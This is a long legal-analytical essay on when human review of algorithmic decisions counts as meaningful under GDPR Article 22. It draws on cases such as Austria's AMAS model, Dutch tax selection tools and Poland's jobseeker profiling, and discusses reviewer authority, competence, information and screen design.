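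The public employment service, known as AMS, developed a statistical model called AMAS to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The model used data such as age group, sex, education, health impairments, care duties and previous career. It then placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. AMS intended to give the most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. A low estimate could therefore reduce the help a person received.

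Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final decision. They could also learn about factors not included in the model, such as motivation, debts, addiction and housing. Advisers would have had to use AMAS from January 2021, but the Austrian data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The authority accepted that advisers had the final say under internal guidelines. It objected that the guidelines did not bind AMS externally and that advisers might still rely on the profile alone in individual cases. It also argued that shorter consultations made advisers more likely to accept the result routinely.

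The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and thought the guidelines and training showed that advisers would decide. It treated the possibility that advisers might routinely accept the results as a separate question about how AMS carried out its duties.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected this reasoning. It said that AMAS could itself be making a solely automated decision if its estimate was decisive for which group a jobseeker was put in and this significantly affected the jobseeker. The advisers' final say did not rule this out, because the lenders in SCHUFA had also had the final say. The court accepted that guidance and training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but said the estimate could still be decisive.

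This is a demanding reading of SCHUFA. An adviser may think about each result, as the training intended, and still give it so much weight that it determines the group. An organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 would then have to show what else its advisers considered and how much that mattered. But the court did not find that AMAS broke the law. It sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings on which other factors advisers would consider, or to what extent.

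On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports the court's reasoning that advisers kept full authority and could use additional information to override the algorithm. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives a similar account of the 30-page decision. Authority alone should not have been enough after the 2023 judgment, so the ruling probably depends mainly on the additional information. That is a reasonable ground if advisers would have changed the group of a motivated jobseeker with a poor estimate. But the ban had stopped AMAS before its national launch, so there was no record of how advisers across the country used it in ordinary work.

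The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. VOL.AT reports that AMS had to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020 and that its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out a revival. This left no system to use, although Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting continued use of AMAS.

In a case described in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a lower court in Austria has since applied the test to credit scoring again. The court asked only whether the score was decisive for the contract, and found that it was a decisive factor in how the business proceeded with the customer. A factor can be decisive for the next step, such as a demand for payment in advance, without leading to refusal in almost all cases. This version of the test may therefore apply to situations beyond the facts of SCHUFA.

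### Dutch tools that select people for inspection

In the Netherlands, the dispute concerned software that selects people for officials to check. The tax administration runs every income tax return through selection rules. If no rule applies, the system issues the assessment automatically. If a rule applies, the return can go to an official. Many rules rest on general assumptions, for example that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes. Officials use similar tools for benefit claims.

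After SCHUFA, the Dutch finance ministry asked the state advocate, the government's outside lawyer, whether it was lawful to use profiling to select people for closer checks. According to Çapkurt, the state advocate advised in March 2024 that a decision to check someone more closely, if based on profiling, is probably a solely automated decision that significantly affects that person. The advice alarmed the cabinet because it meant that risk profiling throughout the government could be unlawful. Dutch law contains a general exception for automated decisions by public bodies, but it excludes decisions based on profiling, and no sector had a specific law to fill the gap.

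The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) took a different view in its opinion of 10 October 2024, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. It agreed that selecting a return is a "decision" based on profiling, and noted that a system which marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the other 99% by giving them a low-risk profile. But it did not think that an ordinary check significantly affects someone, even if the check takes time, delays the assessment or makes an error more likely to be found.

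The authority therefore allowed such selection without a specific law if five conditions are met. The public body must examine and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and must check periodically for discrimination that occurs anyway. The selection may have consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement. It must not automatically have other significant effects, and the body must make the selection sufficiently known to the person concerned.

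Suppose the rules select 5,000 of 100,000 returns. The other 95,000 taxpayers receive fully automated assessments, which have legal effects. The authority considered these lawful under the general Dutch exception because the amounts follow from the figures in the return and other known facts, not from the profile. For the 5,000, an official checks whether the assumption behind the rule is true of each taxpayer. Their assessments fall outside Article 22, provided the official understands how the rule works, which requires training as well as access to information.

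Selection can also have effects separate from the tax bill. The authority would consider these potentially significant if being selected one year led to selection in later years, if the tax administration shared the risk label with other bodies, or if certain groups faced a substantially higher chance of investigation over time. A home visit is another example, and it results from a solely automated decision if the computer in effect chooses who gets one and the official doesn't know how the rule works.

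The two opinions differ mainly over whether being singled out for a check is serious enough in itself. The authority's view is convincing when the check is a request to send in a receipt, but weaker when selection is the first step towards an intrusive investigation. Çapkurt mentions a Rotterdam algorithm that assessed welfare recipients and mainly flagged young mothers and people with limited Dutch as fraud risks. Even if a careful official had concluded each investigation, the burden of being investigated would still have fallen unevenly. The authority's conditions on discrimination and repeated effects address this problem, but they depend on public bodies noticing it themselves.

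Çapkurt called the authority's opinion questionable, arguing that parts of it were hard to reconcile with Article 22(1) and that the authority had overlooked further requirements in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

A member of Parliament had raised a similar question before Çapkurt's article appeared, asking in a committee debate on 28 January 2025 whether the authority had been less strict than the CJEU. The state secretary for justice and security (Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid) replied in a letter of 6 March 2025, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, that he found no sign of this. He read SCHUFA as showing that human involvement alone is not enough when a decision depends mainly on an earlier automated assessment, and said the authority likewise required the involvement to be meaningful.

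That comparison is fair, but it concentrates on the point where the authority and the Court most clearly agree. The letter does not discuss the state advocate's argument that the selection itself may significantly affect people. If a court accepted that argument, an official's careful work after the selection would come too late to count as meaningful human involvement.

### When the human has to be involved

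The Dutch authority placed human involvement after the system's decision but before that decision affects the person. In its draft guidance for the UK, the ICO similarly requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision to someone, while the reviewer can still change the outcome.

The ICO also does not treat designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, because that work happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. This applies even though an engineer who designs a scoring model may have more influence over refusals than any clerk. Typing in the data is not enough either if the system then makes the decision. In both cases, a person has contributed to the process without considering whether this applicant should get this result.

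The ICO makes an allowance for simple rules. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its system rejects the others, the shop has made the decision in advance and the system only carries it out. If a system evaluates a person's data to assess their risk, the system makes the decision. The line will be hard to draw for rules that look simple but stand in for a judgment about people, such as a minimum number of years at the same address.

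### A hiring funnel with 1,000 applicants

An employer receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs. A screening tool scores them all and rejects 700 without anyone reading them. A recruiter reads the other 300 carefully, sometimes disagrees with the tool, and chooses the ten people to hire.

The 700 rejections are solely automated decisions. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. The recruiter's 290 rejections and ten job offers are probably human decisions, if the recruiter had the necessary authority and information. The 700 rejections are still solely automated even though a person chose everyone the employer hired. If the recruiter disagreed with the tool about 60 of the 300 applicants they saw, that would be good evidence of independent judgment, but only for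 those 300.

Now suppose the recruiter checks a random 35 of the 700 rejections before they go out and reverses four of them. The other 665 remain solely automated because nobody looked at them. The check is still useful because it suggests that about 76 of those applicants might also have deserved a reading, although a sample of 35 gives only a rough estimate. The employer now knows that its tool has a problem but has not yet done anything for those applicants.

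The answer may differ for applicants who fail a fixed requirement. If 200 of the 700 lacked a driving licence that the job required, the employer could argue in the UK that it had itself decided to reject them when it set the rule. The argument is weaker in the EU, where Article 22 is not limited to profiling and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens regards any choice a system makes as a decision if it has consequences for an individual.

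In a variation of this example, the tool rejects nobody. It ranks the applicants from 1 to 1,000, and the recruiter starts at the top and stops at number 300. The employer then sends a rejection to everyone else.

The 700 rejections are probably still solely automated decisions, even though the software never produced the word "reject". The employer could argue that a human made them, because the recruiter chose where to stop and was free to continue. But the recruiter decided only how many applications to read, and the ranking determined which ones. Nobody considered whether applicant 301 was suitable for the job, and the ICO expects the human to assess each decision about each person. The reasoning in SCHUFA leads to the same result, since a low rank led to rejection in every case.

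The result would change if the recruiter used the ranking only as a reading order and considered all 1,000 applications before the employer rejected anyone. It might also change if the list were in order of arrival. Applicant 301 would still go unread, but because of when they applied and when the recruiter stopped reading, not because of an automated assessment. It is hard to describe that as the kind of evaluation that concerned the Court in SCHUFA.

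## Whether the reviewer can change the outcome

A reviewer may see a case in time and still be unable to change the result. The Article 29 Working Party covered this point with the single word "authority", but a bank clerk who wants to approve a loan that the model would refuse depends on three conditions. The bank must permit the clerk to depart from the model's output, the software must offer a workable way to do so, and the clerk must not expect a penalty for it. A clerk who has only the bank's permission has formal authority but no practical authority.

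An organisation can easily grant and prove a reviewer's formal authority to change a decision with one sentence in a staff manual. The reviewer still has that authority on paper even if overriding a decision requires a manager's password and every clerk who did so last year received a worse appraisal.

### What the regulators expect

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation text covers all three. On permission, the authority wants reviewers to be allowed to overrule an outcome and to do so when necessary. On means, it gives the example of a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has picked the wrong person, but can do nothing because nobody has ever explained how to make changes in the system.

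The authority warns that reviewers may hold back in an organisation that is strongly hierarchical or punishes mistakes harshly. It suggests that training should explicitly assure reviewers that they can reject an output without negative consequences. But it also says that reviewers may face consequences for incorrect decisions and that the organisation should be able to check their work. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the authority means that an employer may correct or retrain someone who judges badly, but may not treat rejecting an output as misconduct in itself. Wrongly accepting an output would then deserve the same response as wrongly rejecting one.

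The ICO draft lists "the ability to influence the outcome" separately from "discretion and authority to alter the decision". The first roughly refers to having the means to change the outcome and the second to having permission, though the draft doesn't explain the difference. Its criteria don't mention penalties for overriding the system, but the list is not exhaustive, and a regulator could reasonably find that a clerk who loses part of a bonus for each override has little ability to influence the outcome.

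The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers can act freely only if they fear no explicit or implicit consequences for an override. The paper, which offers no legal interpretation, adds that reviewers may hesitate because the system could later turn out to have been right. In lending, this risk comes almost entirely from approving loans against the score. If the borrower defaults, the file shows which clerk overrode the score, but if a clerk follows the score and refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out.

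### The Polish jobseeker profiles

Poland provides the best-documented example of reviewers who had formal authority but hardly used it. From 2014 to 2019, its public employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), the questionnaire had 24 questions. The software answered eight of them from data the office already held, such as age, sex and education. A counsellor answered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed options, which the labour ministry advised counsellors to conceal from the jobseeker. Each option had a score, from which the software calculated the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness".

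People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the first, whom the software rated as most employable, had fewer options. About a third of jobseekers were put in the third profile, which excluded them from all the regular programmes, and the alternatives were rarely available. Jobseekers could not appeal against their profile, so their main protection against a mistake was a counsellor's willingness to correct it. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish watchdog, recommended a right of appeal in a 2015 report based on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people.

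Counsellors were allowed to change the profile, and the software had an option for it. Under the ministry's handbook, they could do so if they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and answers. But they had to type in a justification, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system registered all changes. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, one counsellor recalled that a trainer who had helped to design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves".

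According to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles the software had set. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it. In later work, the same researchers report that counsellors corrected fewer than 4% of profiles.

Counsellors corrected few profiles, even though they did not think the profiles were mostly right. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm although they were critical of it. Excessive trust in the computer is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. The researchers attributed the reluctance partly to policy and to how the offices were run. Their 2018 article had already pointed to the written justification,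 which took time and exposed the counsellor to ministerial control. Counsellors had little time, since each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014.

The EDPS adds that counsellors lacked training and clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Where managers prohibited overrides, counsellors also lost permission to make them, regardless of the national rules. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the same tool, groups the influences on staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

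Counsellors did influence profiles less visibly, through the answers they entered. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and none of its 22 options covered homelessness. For a homeless jobseeker, some counsellors ticked the nearest option, such as "too much competition". Others looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. Still others made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring produced.

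The 0.58% figure therefore understates how much people shaped the results. This hidden influence probably would not satisfy the legal test. A counsellor who picks answers to obtain a certain profile is doing more than the data entry that the ICO discounts, but the jobseeker cannot see or challenge this influence. It can also do harm, since the third profile cut people off from most help.

### How authority fails, and the signs

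Some organisations let a reviewer flag a doubtful result but leave any change to someone more senior. This can work if the flag pauses the decision and the senior colleague reads the file and has the power to change the result, because the two of them together can then change the outcome. The EDPS cites the algorithm that the UK exams regulator Ofqual used to standardise grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. An examiner can trace a sample of flagged cases and check how many results were changed, and whether the changes were made before the decision took effect.

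A more common problem is that reviewers must give written reasons for departing from the output but not for agreeing with it. Suppose a clerk handles 60 applications a day and doubts the score in 12 of them. Agreeing takes one click, while departing requires an explanation that takes six minutes to write. Acting on every doubt would take 72 minutes, so a clerk with a full queue will probably act only on the strongest ones. Departing is also riskier for the clerk, because an auditor can criticise the written reasons, whereas a careless agreement leaves no explanation to criticise. The imbalance is visible on the screen as a compulsory text box that opens only after the reviewer clicks "reject". A UK immigration tool has the same imbalance.

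Organisations have good grounds for wanting reasons when staff depart from a recommendation, because reasons deter favouritism and help developers find faults in the model. But careless agreement can do as much damage as an unjustified departure, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests training reviewers to justify accepting an outcome as well as rejecting it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove most of the imbalance between agreeing and departing. Organisations could reduce the work by asking for reasons for all departures and a random sample of agreements, without telling reviewers in advance which agreements will be sampled.

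Targets can have the same effect without mentioning agreement. Any target measured in cases per day rewards agreeing with the system if overriding it takes longer. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the results, but management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

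Staff may also serve the company's interests when no target requires it. The EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals, in which employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness even when those interests were only implicit. An examiner should therefore read appraisal forms and bonus rules as well as instructions, and check whether staff departed from the system's output less often after a new target came in.

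Software can also restrict the results a reviewer can choose. If the model recommends refusing a loan of €10,000 and the clerk thinks the applicant could afford €6,000, a screen with only "approve" and "refuse" leaves the clerk with two wrong answers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives a yes/no choice as an example of how an algorithm may limit reviewers who could previously have tailored a solution. Such a screen is acceptable if the decision has only two possible results. If there are more, reviewers tend to leave signs of the restriction, such as notes kept outside the system or, as in Poland, answers that do not match what the person told them.

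A senior office may undo reviewers' changes. Suppose clerks change 40 of 1,000 recommendations, and head office restores the original result in 36 of those cases but never looks at the other 960. If head office reads the 40 files properly, its staff may be meaningfully involved in those decisions, and some of the restorations may be right. The 960 unchecked cases are the larger problem, because they depend on clerks who have learned that disagreeing rarely changes the result. An examiner should compare how often head office reverses clerks who change a recommendation with how often it reverses clerks who accept one, and check whether clerks change fewer recommendations over time.

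### When an organisation limits discretion for the sake of equal treatment

Consistency can be a good reason for an organisation to restrict its reviewers. If one clerk forgives a missed payment and another never does, two applicants with the same history get different answers. The Polish ministry introduced profiling partly because critics said the earlier system allowed arbitrary decisions and produced different policies in different places. A lender might similarly give its clerks bounded discretion, letting them depart from a score only on listed grounds, such as mistaken identity or an outdated debt.

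A reviewer's discretion can arguably be meaningful even when rules limit it. For example, a benefits officer who must refuse anyone above an income limit still has to decide whether an applicant's income is above it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska quote a definition of discretion as the space between rules, and one of their objections to the Polish system was that no legal rules limited the judgments counsellors made at interview. Limits can also protect applicants, because an unconstrained reviewer may bring in prejudices that the model lacks.

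However, the organisation that lists the problems for which a clerk may override the score usually also chose or built the model, and it can list only the problems it has thought of. Applicants most need a human reviewer when their circumstances are unusual. If an applicant's income is low because of parental leave and the list does not mention leave, the clerk can see that the score is misleading but has no authority to override it, even if the clerk can do so for other applicants.

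The regulators' guidance supports parts of both arguments. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that human discretion "does not have to be unbounded", and that a controller may restrict the extra information a reviewer collects, for instance to protect sensitive data. It does not discuss limits imposed for equal treatment. It also says that reviewers should ideally be able to add factors they think relevant, and warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if they are not free to judge which information matters. The ICO does not say how much discretion reviewers need, but it requires discretion in every decision, so a closed list is risky even if it covers most applicants.

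A useful test of a limit is whether it would still make sense without the software. A rule that repayments may not exceed a third of income would, because it is part of the lender's policy, and it leaves the clerk free to disagree with the score. A rule that clerks may depart from no more than 3% of scores makes sense only as a way to stop clerks from overriding the software. If 1,000 people apply in a month and 50 of the scores rest on wrong data, the clerks can correct 30 and must leave the other 20 applicants with results they know are unsound.

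The list of permitted grounds falls between these two rules. It would probably pass if it ended with a general ground for comparable circumstances. Requiring a second signature to use that ground would probably be acceptable too, as long as colleagues actually signed when a case deserved it. The lender could then keep decisions consistent by comparing similar cases and discussing the differences with its clerks.

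### Questions for reviewers and managers

The Dutch authority suggests asking reviewers whether they are allowed to override the automated decision, whether anything makes it difficult, and whether they face negative consequences for doing so. Reviewers may answer such questions cautiously, so an examiner should speak to them without their managers present and ask for demonstrations and recent cases.

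Questions for reviewers:

- Can you show me how you would change this result, and then how you would accept it?
- When did you last depart from the output, and what happened afterwards to the case and to you?
- Have you ever left a result in place that you thought was wrong? Why?
- Is there a result you sometimes want to give but cannot enter?
- Do you ever adjust the data to get a different result?
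- What did your trainer and your manager tell you about making changes?

Questions for managers:

- Which document gives reviewers the power to depart, and what limits does it set?
- Would you keep those limits if you stopped using the system?
- Who reads the log of departures, and does anyone check agreements in the same way?
- How many departures did senior staff reverse last year, and for what reasons?
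- What happens to a flagged case while it waits?
- Which figures affect a reviewer's appraisal or pay?
- What happened to the last reviewer who wrongly departed from the output, and to the last one who wrongly agreed with it?

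## What the reviewer must know and see

A clerk who is free to overrule a credit score still needs a reason to do so. To find one, the clerk must be able to recognise when a result looks wrong and have enough information about the applicant to check it. The Article 29 Working Party addressed both needs by requiring reviewers to have "competence" and to consider "all the relevant data".

### Knowing the job and knowing the system

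According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, competent reviewers have the knowledge and skill to make the decision themselves and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. An experienced loan officer may know that an ice-cream seller earns little in winter, but not that the model treats every month without income as unemployment. The officer may then take a poor score as a sign of real financial trouble. The analyst who built the model understands how it handles those months but may be unable to judge whether the business can repay a loan.

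According to the Dutch authority, a reviewer with no insight into the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment to weigh its output. A clerk could do that for a short application, and would arguably take a meaningful part in the decision without understanding the model. But lenders don't usually want staff to repeat the model's work, so most reviewers will check only part of each file. They can choose the right part only if they know where the model is likely to go wrong.

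The ICO draft requires someone "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the draft puts more emphasis on the reviewer's capacity than earlier guidance did. For the reviewer's knowledge, California requires only an understanding of how to interpret and use the output. A clerk who knows that a score below 540 signals a high chance of default, but not what lowers a score, might meet that part of the Californian rule but would probably fall short in the UK and the Netherlands.

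Probably no jurisdiction requires reviewers to follow the mathematics. The Dutch authority suggests testing whether reviewers know which inputs matter most, how the output changes when an input changes, which groups the system may flag more often, and when its output is likely to be wrong. It expects this to be manageable for systems that follow fixed rules. Machine learning is harder because the computer works out the link between input and output. Even then, a lender can test its model and tell reviewers where it performs badly, for example on people who have recently moved from abroad.

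Some organisations could not provide such training because they don't know enough about their own tools. The same authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the Dutch tax administration's selection tools in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation attached to a letter of 8 August. The tax administration used more than 100 tools and reported human involvement for over three quarters of them. However, it had not recorded how it chose the selection criteria for nearly 15% of the tools, and it did not know or did not state how many rules more than a quarter of them contained. An official can hardly judge whether a rule fits a particular taxpayer if nobody can explain why the rule exists. The authority told the tax administration to find out whether the reported involvement was meaningful.

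When one person cannot master both the subject and the system, the Dutch Data Protection Authority proposes a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide the cases work with colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm. A doctor, for example, may not have time to also become an expert in a diagnostic model.

Such a team helps the person concerned only if its members combine their knowledge before the decision takes effect. If the loan officer can ask the analyst about the ice-cream seller's score and wait for an answer, together they have the necessary competence. But the officer has to assess the score alone if the analyst approved the model last year and has since moved to another department. Each may also assume the other has checked the doubtful point, so the lender should decide in advance who checks what.

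Competence can also fade. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a warning from the European Parliament that people who work alongside AI may miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. A clerk hired after the lender adopted the scoring model may never have assessed a loan without it. The Dutch authority suggests regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm, which would both maintain and test their skills.

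### If the system is better than the reviewer

Even a competent reviewer may be less accurate than the system. In the human-computer interaction (HCI) paper *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) argued that this makes meaningful input very difficult. They reasoned that routinely disagreeing with a system expected to outperform humans would be arbitrary at best and harmful at worst, and concluded that such systems must always count as solely automated.

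That conclusion goes too far if the reviewer has information the system lacks. Suppose a model gets 4 loans in 100 wrong and a clerk working alone gets 8 wrong. If the clerk can see documents that the model never received, and these reveal two of the model's mistakes, the pair could get only 2 wrong. The less accurate clerk can therefore improve the result, provided they depart from the model only when they have such evidence. Veale and colleagues themselves called for systems in which people can add to the machine's results.

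Their argument is much stronger against a clerk who has only the same data as the model. Such a clerk may catch an obviously absurd result, but will otherwise tend to replace a better estimate with a worse one. The value of human review therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer can see.

### Why a score is not enough

Two applicants each receive a credit score of 31 out of 100. One has missed several payments, and the other has the same name as someone who did. A clerk who sees only the score cannot tell the two cases apart, and could approve one and refuse the other only by guessing.

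A reviewer who sees only the score cannot meet the European test, however much training, authority or time they have, because they have not considered the relevant data. In an earlier blog post, the ICO expected reviewers to "weigh-up" and "interpret" a recommendation, which also requires information beyond the recommendation itself.

Most obviously, the clerk needs to see the data the system used. With the list of missed payments on the screen, the clerk might notice that they belong to someone with a different date of birth. The clerk also needs access to relevant facts that the system did not use. In an example from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but the worker had been to the dentist. Its final guidance of July 2025 kept the requirement to look beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data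 Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

More information is not always better for the person concerned, because being asked for it can be a burden. The Dutch authority mentions people whose address field is empty because the law protects their address. A reviewer should be able to find out that the field is empty for a good reason without making the person disclose the address.

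A reviewer who can see the reasons for an output knows what to check first, such as an unusually large payment that caused a fraud flag. The ICO warns that profiling is often so complex that reviewers have difficulty explaining or challenging the result. An explanation on the screen reduces this problem if it accurately shows what determined the score and the reviewer can compare it with the evidence.

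Reviewers should know how often the system is wrong, and about which cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 loan applications are fraudulent. A system flags 90 of them, along with 2% of the 9,900 honest applications, which is another 198. Of its 288 flags, 198 are false, or 69%. A clerk who has heard only that the system clears 98% of honest applicants could easily treat a flag as near proof of fraud, so the share of flags that are false is more useful to know. The Dutch authority asks whether reviewers have a basic knowledge of statistics, which they need to interpret such figures.

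Finally, reviewers need a way to correct or add data. If a clerk can reverse a refusal but cannot remove another person's debts from an applicant's file, the same mistake may lead to another refusal next year. Ideally, the clerk should be able to correct the entry and rerun the score. The software should keep the original entry and the reason for the change, so that an auditor can tell a correction from the kind of adjustment Polish counsellors made to get the profile they wanted.

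### Too much data

Showing the reviewer all the data may not satisfy these requirements. The Dutch Data Protection Authority points out that algorithms often use hundreds or thousands of data points, which a person cannot take in. A clerk who has to scroll through 800 variables will probably look at a few familiar ones and then trust the score.

The form of the data matters as well as the amount. The Dutch authority cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988. Its display required the crew to compare readings by hand and calculate in their heads, on scrap paper or on a calculator. A loan file can cause a milder version of the same problem if it lists income by week, rent by month and debts by year.

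A better first page would show the inputs that affected the result most, any unusual or missing values, and links to the original documents. But whoever chooses what goes on that page affects what the reviewer notices. If it lists only the reasons for suspecting fraud, the reviewer will have to look for innocent explanations elsewhere. An examiner should therefore compare the first page with a few complete files to see what it leaves out.

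### How presentation steers the reviewer

People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they receive, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. A clerk who first reads "potential fraudster" may go through the payslips looking for signs of fraud. The Dutch authority cites research by Green and Chen that found people are more likely to judge something a risk when they see an algorithm's risk score. Even an apparently neutral order can matter, since officials who work through a list of places alphabetically may be more likely to investigate someone in Amsterdam than someone in Zoetermeer.

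Colour can have a similar effect. The Dutch authority warns that a red score may suggest that a person has committed fraud, and prefers a more neutral display. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can read every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

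The colour may not be the only cause, since the ICO also saw managers with many applications neglect low-scoring candidates. Still, a red mark makes it easy to decide which applications to skip. The case also shows that access to the right information is not enough if the reviewer doesn't use it. By contrast, the ICO found meaningful involvement where a recruiter went through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and could also consult CVs.

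A label such as "high risk" gives a reviewer little to check, as does a risk score of 0.5 with no indication of what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests replacing a general score with specific descriptions, such as "risk of theft" or "risk of vandalism". It also suggests varying the presentation so that reviewing does not become routine, but acknowledges that this could change decisions. Two similar applicants might then get different answers because the software described them differently, so a lender should test such variations before using them on real cases.

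Hiding the output until the reviewer has recorded a view, a method known as cognitive forcing, can limit anchoring. The Dutch authority recommends trying this on several cases and comparing the reviewer's decisions with the algorithm's. The method provides evidence of the reviewer's independent view, but it takes longer and prevents the reviewer from using the output to decide where to look.

It also doesn't stop reviewers from changing their minds for poor reasons once they see the output. In another Dutch example, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm has given the applicant's cover letter a 9 for leadership. The interviewer may doubt a sound judgment because it is harder to explain than a number. Recording both the first view and the reason for any change would at least make such changes visible.

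Hiding the score achieves little if reviewers see only flagged cases, because a file's presence in the queue already shows that the system flagged it. The Dutch authority suggests adding some randomly chosen cases that the system did not flag. If 20 of every 100 files are unflagged and the reviewer does not know which, a file's presence in the queue is weaker evidence against the applicant.

### The separate duty in the EU AI Act

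The EU AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems used in credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

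Article 14(4)(b) also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise placing this duty on providers, because the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation and has personal and organisational causes as well as technical ones. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the lender sets the targets and decides how many files a clerk must handle.

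Awareness may not change much. The Polish counsellors already distrusted the profiles they left in place, so a warning about trusting computers would have done little for them. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because it is often difficult to show what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 in areas such as credit and recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start in those areas to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on either date.

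Complying with these duties would not settle whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Suppose a lender's credit model refuses 1,000 people a week. Two well-trained specialists monitor the refusal rates, examine 50 refusals in detail and can suspend the model at any time. This may well be adequate oversight under the AI Act, which aims to reduce a system's risks. But nobody has considered the other 950 applicants, so their refusals are still solely automated.

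The two laws also cover different tools. A simple spreadsheet formula may not count as AI, but a refusal based only on its result can still fall under Article 22. The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a lender's fraud flag may fall outside the Act's oversight duties while Article 22 still applies to a refusal based on it.

### One fraud flag on two screens

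The Dutch authority mentions that a misplaced comma can make an amount look suspiciously high to an algorithm, when a person would quickly recognise a typing error. For example, a Dutch loan applicant who earns €2,845.50 a month, written 2845,50 in the Netherlands, might type the comma one place too far to the right, so that the form stores 28455,0. The lender's software might then compare this with the applicant's bank records, flag the application as probable fraud and recommend refusal.

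Two equally experienced reviewers receive the case, and both have authority to reject the recommendation. The first sees an application number, the words "fraud risk 94" in red, and buttons to confirm or clear the flag. The second sees the flag and the main reason for it in plain black type, along with the declared income as the applicant typed it, the last three salary payments and the applicant's job. This reviewer can also open the payslip, correct an entry or contact the applicant.

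| What the reviewer might want to know | Red score alone | Flag with its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system flag the application? | No way to tell. | The declared income is ten times the salary payments. |
| Could the data be wrong? | No way to tell. A typing error and a forged document produce the same screen. | Yes. Both amounts have the same digits, and the declared one has a single digit after the comma. |
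| What was the applicant's real income? | No way to tell. | The payslip shows it, and the applicant can confirm it. |
| Would the flag remain after a correction? | No way to test this. | The reviewer can enter 2845,50 and run the check again. |
| Does the system flag some groups unfairly? | No way to tell. | No way to tell from one case. This takes figures on many applicants. |

If the first reviewer clears the flag, the applicant gets the right result by luck. If the reviewer confirms it, the refusal is solely automated, because the reviewer had no information with which to question it. The refusal would not be solely automated if the reviewer had opened the full file in another program before deciding. An examiner should therefore check which files reviewers open, as well as what the main screen shows.

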